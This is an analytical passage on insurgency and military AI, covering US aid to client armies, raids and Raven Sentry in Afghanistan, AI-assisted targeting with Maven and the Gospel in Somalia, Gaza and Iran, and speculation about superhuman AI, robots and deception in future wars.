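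The two governments disagree about what the army is for. In many weak states, powerful people avoid fighting one another because each gets a share of the spoils that roughly matches his strength. A ruler there may have more to fear from his own generals than from insurgents. So he lets officers steal, which gives them a reason to keep him in power, or he involves them in crimes that tie their fate to his. He may also divide up commands and promote officers for loyalty rather than skill. The Americans then see a failing army, although it is doing what the ruler most needs, which is keeping him in power.

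American officials find this hard to detect because such aid is meant to keep the number of Americans in the country small. Also, if the United States pays the soldiers, the ruler can spend his own revenue on his allies instead.

Even if American officials catch a client leader evading reform, they need a credible threat to cut off aid. American presidents usually win support for the aid by telling Congress that the client's survival is vital to the United States. The client hears this too and concludes that the Americans will stay whatever he does. But if they convince him that they might leave, he has a new reason to avoid reform, because it could provoke a coup and the Americans might not be there to save him.

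The following numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation could work. Each is a ruler's chance of losing power in a given year:

| | To a coup or rival faction | To insurgents, if the Americans stay | To insurgents, if the Americans leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal but weak army | 2% | 1% | 40% |
| Capable, independent army | 10% | 1% | 10% |

If he is sure the Americans will stay, the weak army is safer, with a total risk of about 3 per cent compared with 11 per cent for the capable one. If he is sure they will leave, the capable army is safer, at about 20 per cent compared with 42 per cent for the weak one. He should prefer the capable army only if he thinks the chance of their leaving that year is above roughly 27 per cent. By the time he thinks so, it may be too late, because a capable army takes years to build.

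South Korea shows that such aid can work. The North Korean invasion of 1950 threatened President Syngman Rhee more than any domestic rival, so his interests largely matched those of the United States. The United States also took command of his army, supervised unit budgets and controlled promotions. By January 1953 South Koreans held 59 per cent of the front line. *Small Footprint, Small Payoff* (Biddle, Macdonald and Baker, 2018) concludes that American aid is rarely this intrusive or conditional, and that its usual benefits are modest.

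The case studies support this theory better than the statistics do. Biddle reports that more corrupt countries tend to receive more American military aid, but the correlation is only 0.14 and could be due to chance. The theory also explains only part of the failure in Afghanistan. The American design of the Afghan forces contributed too, and even a perfectly motivated Afghan president would have inherited that problem. SIGAR found that the Americans had modelled the Afghan forces on their own, which left the Afghans dependent on American support and on skills that few of their units had.

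### Raids and strikes

While the Afghan army struggled, American special operations forces kept up the cycle of raids they had developed in Iraq. McChrystal and Petraeus, successive commanders in Afghanistan, spoke of protecting the population but also relied on large numbers of raids and drone strikes.

Schroden, who analysed the war for 13 years as it was fought, judged in 2026 that this worked fairly well against al-Qaeda and badly against the Taliban. Al-Qaeda was small, hierarchical and mostly Arab, while the Taliban were 30 to 50 times as numerous, deliberately decentralised and entirely Afghan. The Taliban grew almost continuously, even though American forces killed thousands of their commanders and perhaps 10,000 or more fighters, and at the height of the war often destroyed whole cells within days.

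The Americans were removing a great many fighters, but new recruits more than replaced them. Public estimates of how often a raid or strike got its intended target ranged from 50 to 95 per cent. At ten raids a night, the pace McChrystal's task force had reached, even the higher figure means about 180 misses a year, and the lower one means about 1,800. In some of these the target was probably just away, but many were raids on families with little or no connection to the insurgency.

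Schroden thinks the method came from theories about destroying physical systems such as power grids, where engineers can predict the effect of removing a part. It is much harder to predict how people will replace a dead commander. Intelligence officers also concentrated on the enemy's networks and paid little attention to how raids affected everyone else. *We Owned the Night, We Lost the War* (Van Horrick, 2026), a review of Schroden's book on the subject, adds that the number of missions became the only measure commanders could rely on, since much of the other data was poor.

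Schroden calls the raids counterproductive. That may be right, but the Taliban's growth does not prove it. The Taliban also benefited from Pakistani help and the government's unpopularity, and they might have grown faster without the raids. The evidence that the raids were insufficient is much stronger, because the raids continued for years at a very high rate and the Taliban still won.

### Whose violence people blamed

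Asking Afghan villagers whether they supported the Taliban could have put them in danger, and many would not have answered honestly. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) therefore measured support indirectly, with an endorsement experiment. Interviewers ask people about a policy and tell a randomly chosen group that one side in the war supports it. If that group likes the policy less than the people who weren't told, they probably dislike the side that endorsed it.

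They used this method in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces, where the Taliban insurgency was strongest. People harmed by the NATO-led force supported it less and the Taliban more. Harm by the Taliban reduced support for the Taliban by a smaller amount and did not increase support for the NATO-led force.

This limits what precision can achieve. If better weapons and intelligence let the foreign force stop harming civilians altogether, it would no longer lose support that way. But avoiding harm would not win people over, and the force could not count on Taliban brutality to do so either. It would be left with whatever support it had before anyone was hurt, which in these villages might not be much.

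The researchers could randomise the endorsements but not the harm, so some of the difference may have existed before anyone was hurt. Attitudes may also have differed in other parts of Afghanistan, where fewer people saw the Taliban as their own. In Iraq, civilians sent in more tips after insurgents killed civilians, so the imbalance is probably not universal. Still, identity seems to have mattered. Lyall, Shiraito and Imai's *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing*, a separate survey of 2,700 Afghans about informing on insurgents, found that people tended to favour their own ethnic group.

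A precise weapon also depends on someone choosing the right target. At the end of August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul hit the car it was aimed at. The operators thought they were attacking an Islamic State cell, but they killed an aid worker and seven children (Barndollar, 2026, *Five Years Later, Biden Was Proven Right in Withdrawing From Afghanistan*).

### Raven Sentry

As American troops began leaving in 2019, they lost many of their informants, surveillance aircraft and analysts. A small team at the special operations headquarters tried to make up for some of this with Raven Sentry, an AI system that predicted attacks on district and provincial centres. Spahr, a participant who was chief of staff of the coalition's intelligence directorate, wrote the main account, *Raven Sentry* (2024).

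The team used only unclassified data, so that civilian engineers from Silicon Valley could work on it and the Afghans could see the results. Analysts first used press reports to find past attacks, then searched commercial satellite images and social media posts from the preceding weeks for warning signs, such as movement along a known insurgent route, unusual activity around a mosque or markets closing early. Some attacks closely resembled attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s, at the same places and times of year and even with the same weapons.

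The system learned from three databases of past attacks, then monitored 17 commercial sources of geographical data, along with news and other public information. It raised its risk estimate when conditions suited an attack, usually on dry nights above 4°C with little moonlight. A single unusual event rarely triggered a warning. A typical warning might predict an attack on Jalalabad within a 12-day period and 41 deaths, with a likely range of 27 to 55. Analysts checked these warnings against other intelligence before anyone acted on them.

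In tests on more than 41 attacks in five violent provinces, the system usually gave more than the 48 hours' warning the team wanted. By October 2020 the analysts put its accuracy at about 70 per cent, and it began running full-time. Spahr does not explain what the 70 per cent measures. The team deliberately accepted some false alarms, as doctors do in cancer screening, and the usefulness of a warning is hard to judge without knowing how many there were. Still, building a working system from public data in about a year was a considerable technical achievement.

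It ran for only ten months before the government it was helping to protect collapsed. It made little difference partly because the trial was so short, but probably more because of how the government fell.

### The summer of 2021

In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, promising to withdraw. The Afghan government had no part in the talks. In April 2021 President Joe Biden announced that the remaining troops would leave by 11 September, and in May the Taliban began a general offensive. By July they held half the country's districts, many of them taken without resistance. On 6 August they took Zaranj, the first provincial capital to fall, and a member of parliament from the province said nobody had fought for the city. On 15 August President Ashraf Ghani fled by helicopter and the Taliban entered Kabul.

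In July Biden had said that the Afghans had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban. Khalid Payenda, the former acting finance minister, later said there had been 40,000 to 50,000 at best and the rest were ghost soldiers. He may have exaggerated, but the official records were plainly unreliable. On 14 August, when the Taliban held most of the country, the payroll system listed 112,924 police officers, 93.5 per cent of them as present for duty.

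Many of the real soldiers put down their weapons and went home. By most estimates more than 60,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died in the war, so a general unwillingness to fight does not explain this well. A soldier who expected the neighbouring posts to surrender had little to gain by holding out, and each surrender made the next more likely. Barndollar points out that much the same had happened to the Taliban in 2001.

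Raven Sentry could not replace missing soldiers or give the rest a reason to die for a government they expected to fall. Its warnings of attacks could save lives in a garrison in an ordinary year, if aircraft or reinforcements were available. Where the Taliban arranged a surrender in advance, there might be no attack to predict.

SIGAR identified six causes of the government's collapse, several of them political and none a shortage of firepower. Ghani's government never believed that the Americans would leave, so it did not prepare, as Biddle's argument would suggest. Its exclusion from the Doha talks weakened it, but it still insisted that the Taliban join the existing republic. The Taliban would not compromise. Ghani relied on a narrow circle of loyalists, and the government had long been corrupt, over-centralised and short of legitimacy.

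### Whether the defeat was inevitable

The Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) argues that the defeat was not inevitable and blames American decisions that made the Taliban's return harder to prevent. The former officials and experts who spoke to SIGAR mostly discussed three such decisions.

Douglas Lute, who coordinated war policy at the White House, thought that excluding the Taliban from the Bonn conference began a slow process that ended with the fall of Kabul in 2021. An early settlement might well have been possible, since the Taliban were then at their weakest. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador to Afghanistan, answered that the Taliban had practically dissolved by 2002, and that nobody could have been expected to see that they still needed a place in politics after their defeat.

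Others blamed the invasion of Iraq, which took priority for drones, special forces and combat brigades. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network disagreed, because she thought the few Americans in Afghanistan were already doing harm and Afghans had probably suffered less than they would have with more of them there. Hazelton also thought more of the same effort would only have made things worse. If the Americans were attacking the wrong people on Sherzai's advice, for example, more troops and aircraft could have meant more mistaken attacks.

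The third decision was the withdrawal. Andrew Natsios, who had run the American aid agency, thought a small force could have stayed indefinitely, as in South Korea. American losses were very low by 2020, largely because the Taliban had stopped attacking American troops in return for the promise to leave. Malkasian saw very little evidence that Afghan forces would have succeeded if the Americans had stayed. Michael McKinley, another former ambassador, objected to calling the war low-casualty because so many Afghans had died.

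SIGAR concludes that the American goals may never have been achievable, whatever the strategy or resources. Many of the people it interviewed agreed and differed mainly over when failure had become unavoidable. They spoke after the collapse, so hindsight may have shaped their views, but it was not the only basis for them. McKinley said that he and some others in government had been discussing a possible collapse five years earlier.

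Whether the United States could have succeeded depends a good deal on the aim. A democratic government that could pay for itself and defeat the Taliban without foreign troops was probably unachievable, because it required too many Afghans to act against what they saw as their own interests. A more modest aim, a settlement with the Taliban in 2002, might have been achievable. The United States largely achieved its original aim of weakening al-Qaeda. Barndollar argues that Afghanistan has not become a haven for global terrorism since the withdrawal, although an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in central Kabul in 2022.

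Congress has its own inquiry into the war, the bipartisan Afghanistan War Commission. In August 2026, Rahmati reported in *US Congress Extends Afghanistan War Commission's Mandate by One Year* that Congress had given the commission another year to finish.

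## Wars fought with AI-assisted targeting, 2017–2026

Raven Sentry warned of attacks so that Afghan garrisons could prepare for them. Most of the AI that has made news in war since 2017 instead helps armies choose what to strike. AI-assisted targeting uses software that combines intelligence feeds and proposes or ranks targets for human approval. The best-known systems are the American Maven and the Israeli Habsora, or "the Gospel". The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war it began against Iran in February 2026.

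### From a yellow box to a strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, the platform commanders now use.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, describes how the software works. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Computer-vision models label possible targets in the images with yellow boxes, and an analyst checks whether each label is right. If a commander wants to strike a target, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons within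 reach by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

In late 2024 Palantir added Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Users could then ask questions in ordinary English, or have the model look for patterns in thousands of detections. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that after a strike the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. (Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon has turned to other companies' models.)

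People therefore make at least two decisions, one about the label and one about the strike. The protection this gives depends on how much time they have and what other information they can check. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust the machine's output.

The clearest effect of these systems is to increase the number of targets an army can process in a day. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an American corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's main targeting team, which had more than 2,000 people. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had increased the speed another fivefold.

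According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Maven was already much faster than people at that point, and the software has improved a lot since then.

An army that approves targets faster also makes more mistakes, unless its accuracy improves enough to compensate. If 1 per cent of the targets it approves are wrong, it makes one mistake every two days at 50 targets a day, and five a day at 500. To keep the number of mistakes constant, it would have to cut its error rate to 0.1 per cent.

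### Somalia after December 2017

One of the first places the American military used Maven was Somalia, where it had fought the Islamist group al-Shabaab for years with drones and special forces. According to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, and its first models were trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

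*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses records from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after it. The Intercept published a version as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures below come from a summary of that version, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

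| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Before Maven there were 0.39 documented civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 extra deaths came from a rise of about a third in deaths per strike. With totals this small, two or three unusually deadly strikes could account for that rise.

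Shabibi does not say that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike without new software. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven contributed to, so outsiders cannot compare them with the others.

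Later figures suggest that policy mattered a good deal. Common Dreams quotes a count of 63 American air strikes in Somalia in 2019, under Trump, and 51 in all four years of Biden's presidency. Maven was older and better under Biden, so the number of strikes did not simply rise with the technology. Common Dreams also gives an Airwars estimate of at least 92 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007. The table gives 104 for only four years, so the totals evidently depend on which reports Airwars includes.

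Shabibi seems right in his more modest conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. This matters because officials and companies often say such software makes war more precise. A Palantir spokesperson told Shabibi that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

An incident in Syria shows that a correct detection can still lead to a bad strike. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost his right arm. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

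If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle but did not identify who was inside. Identifying the people in a target is an old problem, and it comes up more often when software finds more vehicles.

### Gaza

Israel had been using the Gospel, an AI system that recommends targets, for some years before the war that began in October 2023. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site ynet in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the 2021 war, compared with the about 50 a year the military had previously found there.

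After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's government said it would destroy the group's military and governing capabilities and bring home the 251 hostages. By early November the military said its targeting division had identified more than 12,000 targets in Gaza, but it did not say how many came from the Gospel. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that bombing guided "to a significant degree by AI" killed tens of thousands of innocent people there, many of them children. He thinks the people who made the final decisions deferred to the software's recommendations.

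Human decisions about acceptable civilian losses probably mattered at least as much as the software. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israeli commanders had loosened the rules at the start of the Gaza war to let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. Software that finds low-ranking fighters at home is far deadlier to their families under that rule than under a stricter one.

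Israel did enormous damage to Hamas and killed most of its senior commanders. Israeli soldiers killed Yahya Sinwar, the group's leader, in October 2024 after running into him by chance. But they rescued only eight hostages alive, and most of the other surviving hostages came home through deals with Hamas. When a ceasefire took effect in October 2025, Israeli troops held about half of Gaza. Hamas was policing much of the rest and had not given up its weapons.

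Force could achieve some of Israel's aims, such as killing commanders and blowing up tunnels. Replacing Hamas as the government also required someone else to govern, which finding more targets could not provide. The Israeli government had ruled out the most obvious candidate, the Palestinian Authority. The bombing may also have helped Hamas recruit, as American bombing helped the Viet Cong in South Vietnam, but nobody has data on Gaza as good as the hamlet scores from that war.

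### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026) says the original goals were to degrade Iran's missile capabilities and destroy what remained of its nuclear programme.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the Pentagon's name for its campaign against Iran. The opening strikes killed the country's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. American forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the air war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says this took a month, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that it took 38 days. Over 38 days, that averages about 340 targets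 a day.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the opening of the Iran operations was nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). CSIS describes the same 1,000 targets as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Both cannot be right about the number of strikes, since the 2003 campaign managed about half as many without Maven. The tenfold figure may be closer to the truth for preparing targets than for the bombing itself, which also depends on aircraft, missiles and crews.

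It is hard to say how much of the campaign's pace was due to AI. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how Maven had performed, though the Pentagon did publish usage figures. Classified use rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, and at the peak Maven's language models were processing about 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. The staff evidently found the tools useful, but heavy use is another measure of effort.

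Striking faster has military value. With a fixed list of 13,000 targets, an air force that strikes 340 a day needs 38 days to finish, and one that strikes 3,400 a day needs less than four. The faster air force destroys more missile launchers before they can fire or hide, and gives the enemy less time to make repairs. But in both cases, the enemy's government still decides what to do once the list is finished.

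### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Arquilla puts the death toll at 150 and O'Connor at 156, and both say 120 of the dead were children. Other reports put the total above 170, and Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. Even by the lowest count, it was the deadliest reported strike of the war, as Frankel (2026) noted in June in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

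The building had once been part of a military base and stood next to a site of the Revolutionary Guards, the branch of Iran's armed forces that protects the regime. American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But American officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error rather than the new technology.

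Investigators later found that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. The people preparing the strike reportedly missed this warning, partly because the military's systems were not connected. Central Command had the findings of an independent investigation by April, but the Pentagon had still not published them in late November.

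These accounts are compatible. The wrong information was old and came from people, and a fast process carried it through to a missile launch. Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, each gets just under three minutes of consideration. This calculation is too simple, because many people review targets at the same time and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list well in advance. Still, someone with an hour for each target would have been more likely to look at a recent satellite picture and notice a playground.

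Similar disasters happened before Maven. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) begins with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in October 2015. Larry Lewis, a former American government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions. He thinks AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies how the military already works.

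Lewis also says that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The same kind of software could probably have prevented the strike on the school. Language models are good at searching old reports for anything that contradicts a target's description, and the search would have taken seconds. The Pentagon's priority had been to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it.

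Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that this is a general problem. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has required its offices to adopt the newest AI models within 30 days of release, but it has not expanded its capacity to test them at anything like the same rate. In June a presidential memorandum called for reliable, controllable AI but did not name an office to check for this or fund the work.

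### The fight moves to the Strait of Hormuz

The heavy bombing stopped in early April, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. By then the main dispute was over the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow channel that carries much of the world's oil out of the Persian Gulf. Iran claimed control of the strait and was threatening ships there. In July the ceasefire broke down and American aircraft bombed Iran's southern coast for about two weeks.

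Cooper then recommended stopping the strikes. According to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), he said they had greatly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. He saw no point in continuing unless Trump returned to full-scale war. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July.

Cooper's remark was about the two-week campaign around the strait, although some later accounts imply that the United States had run out of targets in Iran as a whole. He also said that a fifth of the targets from Operation Epic Fury had not been hit. If the 13,000 strikes covered the other four-fifths, about 3,000 targets remained. The United States was short of targets whose destruction would help reopen the strait, and software that finds targets faster would not have helped much with that.

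Other shortages were more serious. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately warned that the United States was short of the interceptor missiles that protect its troops and allies. In August senior commanders warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a classified document that the operations against Iran were unsustainable, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the end of that month Trump was considering new strikes to stop Iran from rebuilding its radar and missiles near the Strait of Hormuz, Axios reported in *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (2026).

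The war continued at a much lower intensity in early December. Khamenei's son had succeeded him. Talks had stalled despite the June memorandum, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), and the American navy was blockading Iran's ports. On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported more attacks on tankers. The same day, Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable.

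Trump argued that the blockade was choking Iran's economy, so he needed neither a deal nor more bombing. He may be right, since Iran's economy can withstand only so much. But a blockade is a test of endurance, which the quick air campaign might have been expected to avoid. The American side was under strain too. Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November, and O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice-President JD Vance both accepted that the war had probably contributed. Mack's theory would predict roughly this result, although voters also had many other concerns.

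### Mistaking output for progress

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the war went wrong because its leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the targeting systems help an army strike as many valuable targets as possible but don't assess whether more strikes lead to success. He thinks American leaders were surprised when more strikes did not bring success.

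Arquilla, who has studied American defence policy for decades, blames the Air Force's obsession with tempo. He describes a goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each decision. In his view, the war was another failure of strategic air power, the long-held hope of winning by bombing alone, and AI made no difference to the result. Defense One (2026) similarly argues that the campaign had no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. It says the habit of trying to produce targets faster than an enemy can respond dates back to Vietnam.

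The American target count in 2026 strongly resembles the tallies from Vietnam, where Westmoreland's headquarters counted bodies and the Air Force counted trucks on the trail that Igloo White monitored. The White House published a total of 13,000 targets, including 2,000 command posts and 1,450 industrial sites. This count is probably much more accurate than the Vietnam tallies, since satellites can photograph a destroyed factory. But it has the same weakness as a measure of progress, because it does not show how close Iran was to accepting American terms.

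The critics have less evidence about what leaders believed. The administration's frequent declarations of victory are weak evidence, because governments at war declare victory whatever they think. At least one senior commander distinguished the number of strikes from their usefulness. Cooper, who in March had praised the AI tools for helping commanders decide faster than the enemy could react, told his superiors in July that more bombing was pointless. Trump took the advice, whereas in Vietnam the government began to withdraw only after several years and a change of president.

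Feldstein's argument is more convincing about the decision to start the war. A president who hears that his forces can strike 1,000 targets and kill the enemy's leader in a day may well expect a short war. Better targeting could then lead a country into wars it would otherwise have avoided, which is close to what Caverley says about machines and voters. Nobody has yet published the records that would show whether this happened in 2026. Johnson and Bush started wars with too much confidence even without such software.

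### What the bombing could achieve

Operation Epic Fury did a great deal of damage and left Iran much weaker than it had been in February. Cooper told senators that the operation had achieved all its objectives, which he described as significantly degrading Iran's military power. CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* reports his estimate that American forces had destroyed more than 90 per cent of Iran's 8,000 naval mines. In the months leading up to December, the navy guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying 2 billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf.

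Former officials also told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do. Nobody used Maven to work out how to get Iran's government to sign an agreement and keep to it, so it seems wrong to blame the system for the stalemate.

The difficulty came more from the United States' aims. Destroying missile factories is a brute-force aim, and the bombing went a long way towards achieving it. Keeping the strait open is mostly a coercive aim, because either Iran has to stop attacking ships or shipowners and their insurers have to accept the risk. If Iran had 8,000 mines and lost 90 per cent of them, it would still have 800, and a handful can keep a tanker away. An air force would have to destroy nearly everything to remove the threat, including small drones that Iran can build quickly and hide almost anywhere.

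Killing Khamenei did not solve this problem either. It took extraordinary intelligence work, but the son who succeeded him had the same reasons to resist and now had his father's death to avenge. American forces had seen something similar after they killed Zarqawi in Iraq and thousands of Taliban commanders in Afghanistan. A government may be able to replace a leader even more easily than an insurgency can, because it has a line of succession.

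The critics and this defender both think that the software increased the number of strikes and that the United States was not short of strikes. They disagree about whether faster targeting did harm by making the bombing look more promising than it was.

Iran is an imperfect guide to irregular wars. It is a state with bases, radars and factories, most of which do not move, so targets were much easier to identify than they would be among guerrillas. The United States was also not trying to win the loyalty of Iranians or keep a client government in power. Somalia and Gaza are closer to Vietnam in these respects, but it is not public which strikes the software contributed to in either place.

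Nobody can rerun these wars without AI to see what difference it made. The closest comparison is the invasion of Iraq, which opened at about half the pace of the war in Iran, with a targeting team 100 times the size of the one in the later exercises, and overthrew Saddam in three weeks. The comparison is crude, since Iran is much larger and Iraq's army was already weak. But American tanks drove into Baghdad, while no troops were on the way to Tehran to take advantage of the bombing that killed Iran's head of state on the first day.

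## What superhuman AI could change in the fighting and its cost

In the war with Iran, AI mostly helped American staff officers do familiar work faster. Superhuman AI might also do things that no army has ever done well, such as picking out a few hundred insurgents in a city of a million people. An intervening power that combined such AI with robots might overcome the two main military causes of failure: the difficulty of finding insurgents and the cost of fighting them.

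The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, made a similar assumption in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026). The paper considers how war would change if human brainpower no longer limited military operations. It compares quantity with quality, hiding with finding, centralised with decentralised command, and cyber attack with cyber defence. Its best-known examples involve advanced armies fighting each other, so applying the findings to insurgencies takes some guesswork.

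### Cheap robots in large numbers

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the RAND example of two air forces. One has 300 superb autonomous fighters, each nine times as deadly as an enemy aircraft. The other has 950 cheaper drones. The researchers used the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War, in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers:

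300 fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

950 drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

By the same equations, the drones win with about 300 still flying when the last fighter goes down. Numbers help in two ways, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

The larger force could also be cheaper. The researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters cost about as much as 200 crewed jets. A robotic fighter doesn't need an ejection seat or regular training flights, and an air force can store it for years like a missile.

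The square law assumes that both sides can find and shoot at each other, which guerrillas try to prevent. But with enough numbers, an occupying army could avoid Mack's choice between spreading out and concentrating. A state that could build a million cheap robots might guard every village and road at once without sending many of its citizens. The United States could never do that in Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan.

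Guards are less useful if nobody talks to them, as the American division in northern Iraq discovered when it mostly drove through its area. A robot that spoke the local dialect and remembered every family might get more tips than a soldier with an interpreter, or people might refuse to speak to it. There is no good evidence yet for either guess.

### Whether detection beats deception

*AI and ISR*, an essay on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, argues that AI will favour the side that is searching. Mobile missile launchers have been able to hide because there is too much forest and open ground, and too much sensor data, for analysts to search in time. Finding a launcher means separating signal from noise, which machine learning is unusually good at. If software can examine everything the sensors record, many hidden forces may become easy to find.

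The RAND researchers are more doubtful, because the side that is hiding can use AI too. They describe a "fog of war machine", software that directs swarms of decoys, generates fake radio traffic and moves troops when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces if that would confuse the enemy more. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had already explained in *Military Deception* why the hider might have the advantage. The hider has complete data on its own forces and can work out how they look to a sensor, while the finder has to learn from data that are noisy, incomplete and possibly fake.

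Another obstacle is that combining reports from many sensors to track many targets is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly once the problem gets large. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because planning delivery routes is NP-hard too, and companies do it every day by accepting good answers instead of the best ones. Geist and Blumenthal reply that such approximations sometimes go wrong, and that a clever opponent can try to make them go wrong more often.

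A more serious limit is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it doesn't have. The North Vietnamese tanks that surprised the Americans in 1972 had probably come down roads without sensors, so a better computer in Thailand would not have detected them. An AI might have suggested where to put more sensors, but someone would still have had to drop them there under fire.

Similarly, the researchers don't expect one brilliant machine to command everything from headquarters, because units at the front will still know things that headquarters doesn't.

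Insurgents need less elaborate deception than armies do, because a man in civilian clothes is hard to pick out among thousands of real civilians. Cameras may record him every day without revealing that he is an insurgent. But he could use AI to flood a telephone tip line with convincing lies about his neighbours, or to forge messages that incriminate a rival. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports that American officials already find the information environment "much less transparent" than it used to be and expect AI to make it worse.

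AI could also expose some kinds of lies that fooled people in earlier wars. When the governor of Kandahar told foreign troops that his rivals were Taliban, the troops had little way to check. A superhuman analyst could have compared his accusations with land disputes, family ties and the times and places of attacks, and might have noticed that he kept naming people he had quarrelled with.

### Insurgents, bystanders and the undecided

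Egel, Robinson and colleagues (2019) thought in *AI and Irregular Warfare* that combining data in real time could deepen understanding of people's routines and relationships, and of how insurgents operate. For example, a phone might go silent before every roadside bombing in a district, and its owner might visit the same garage each time. These facts mean little separately, but combined with a record of who bought the explosives, they could identify a bomb-maker whom no neighbour had dared to report.

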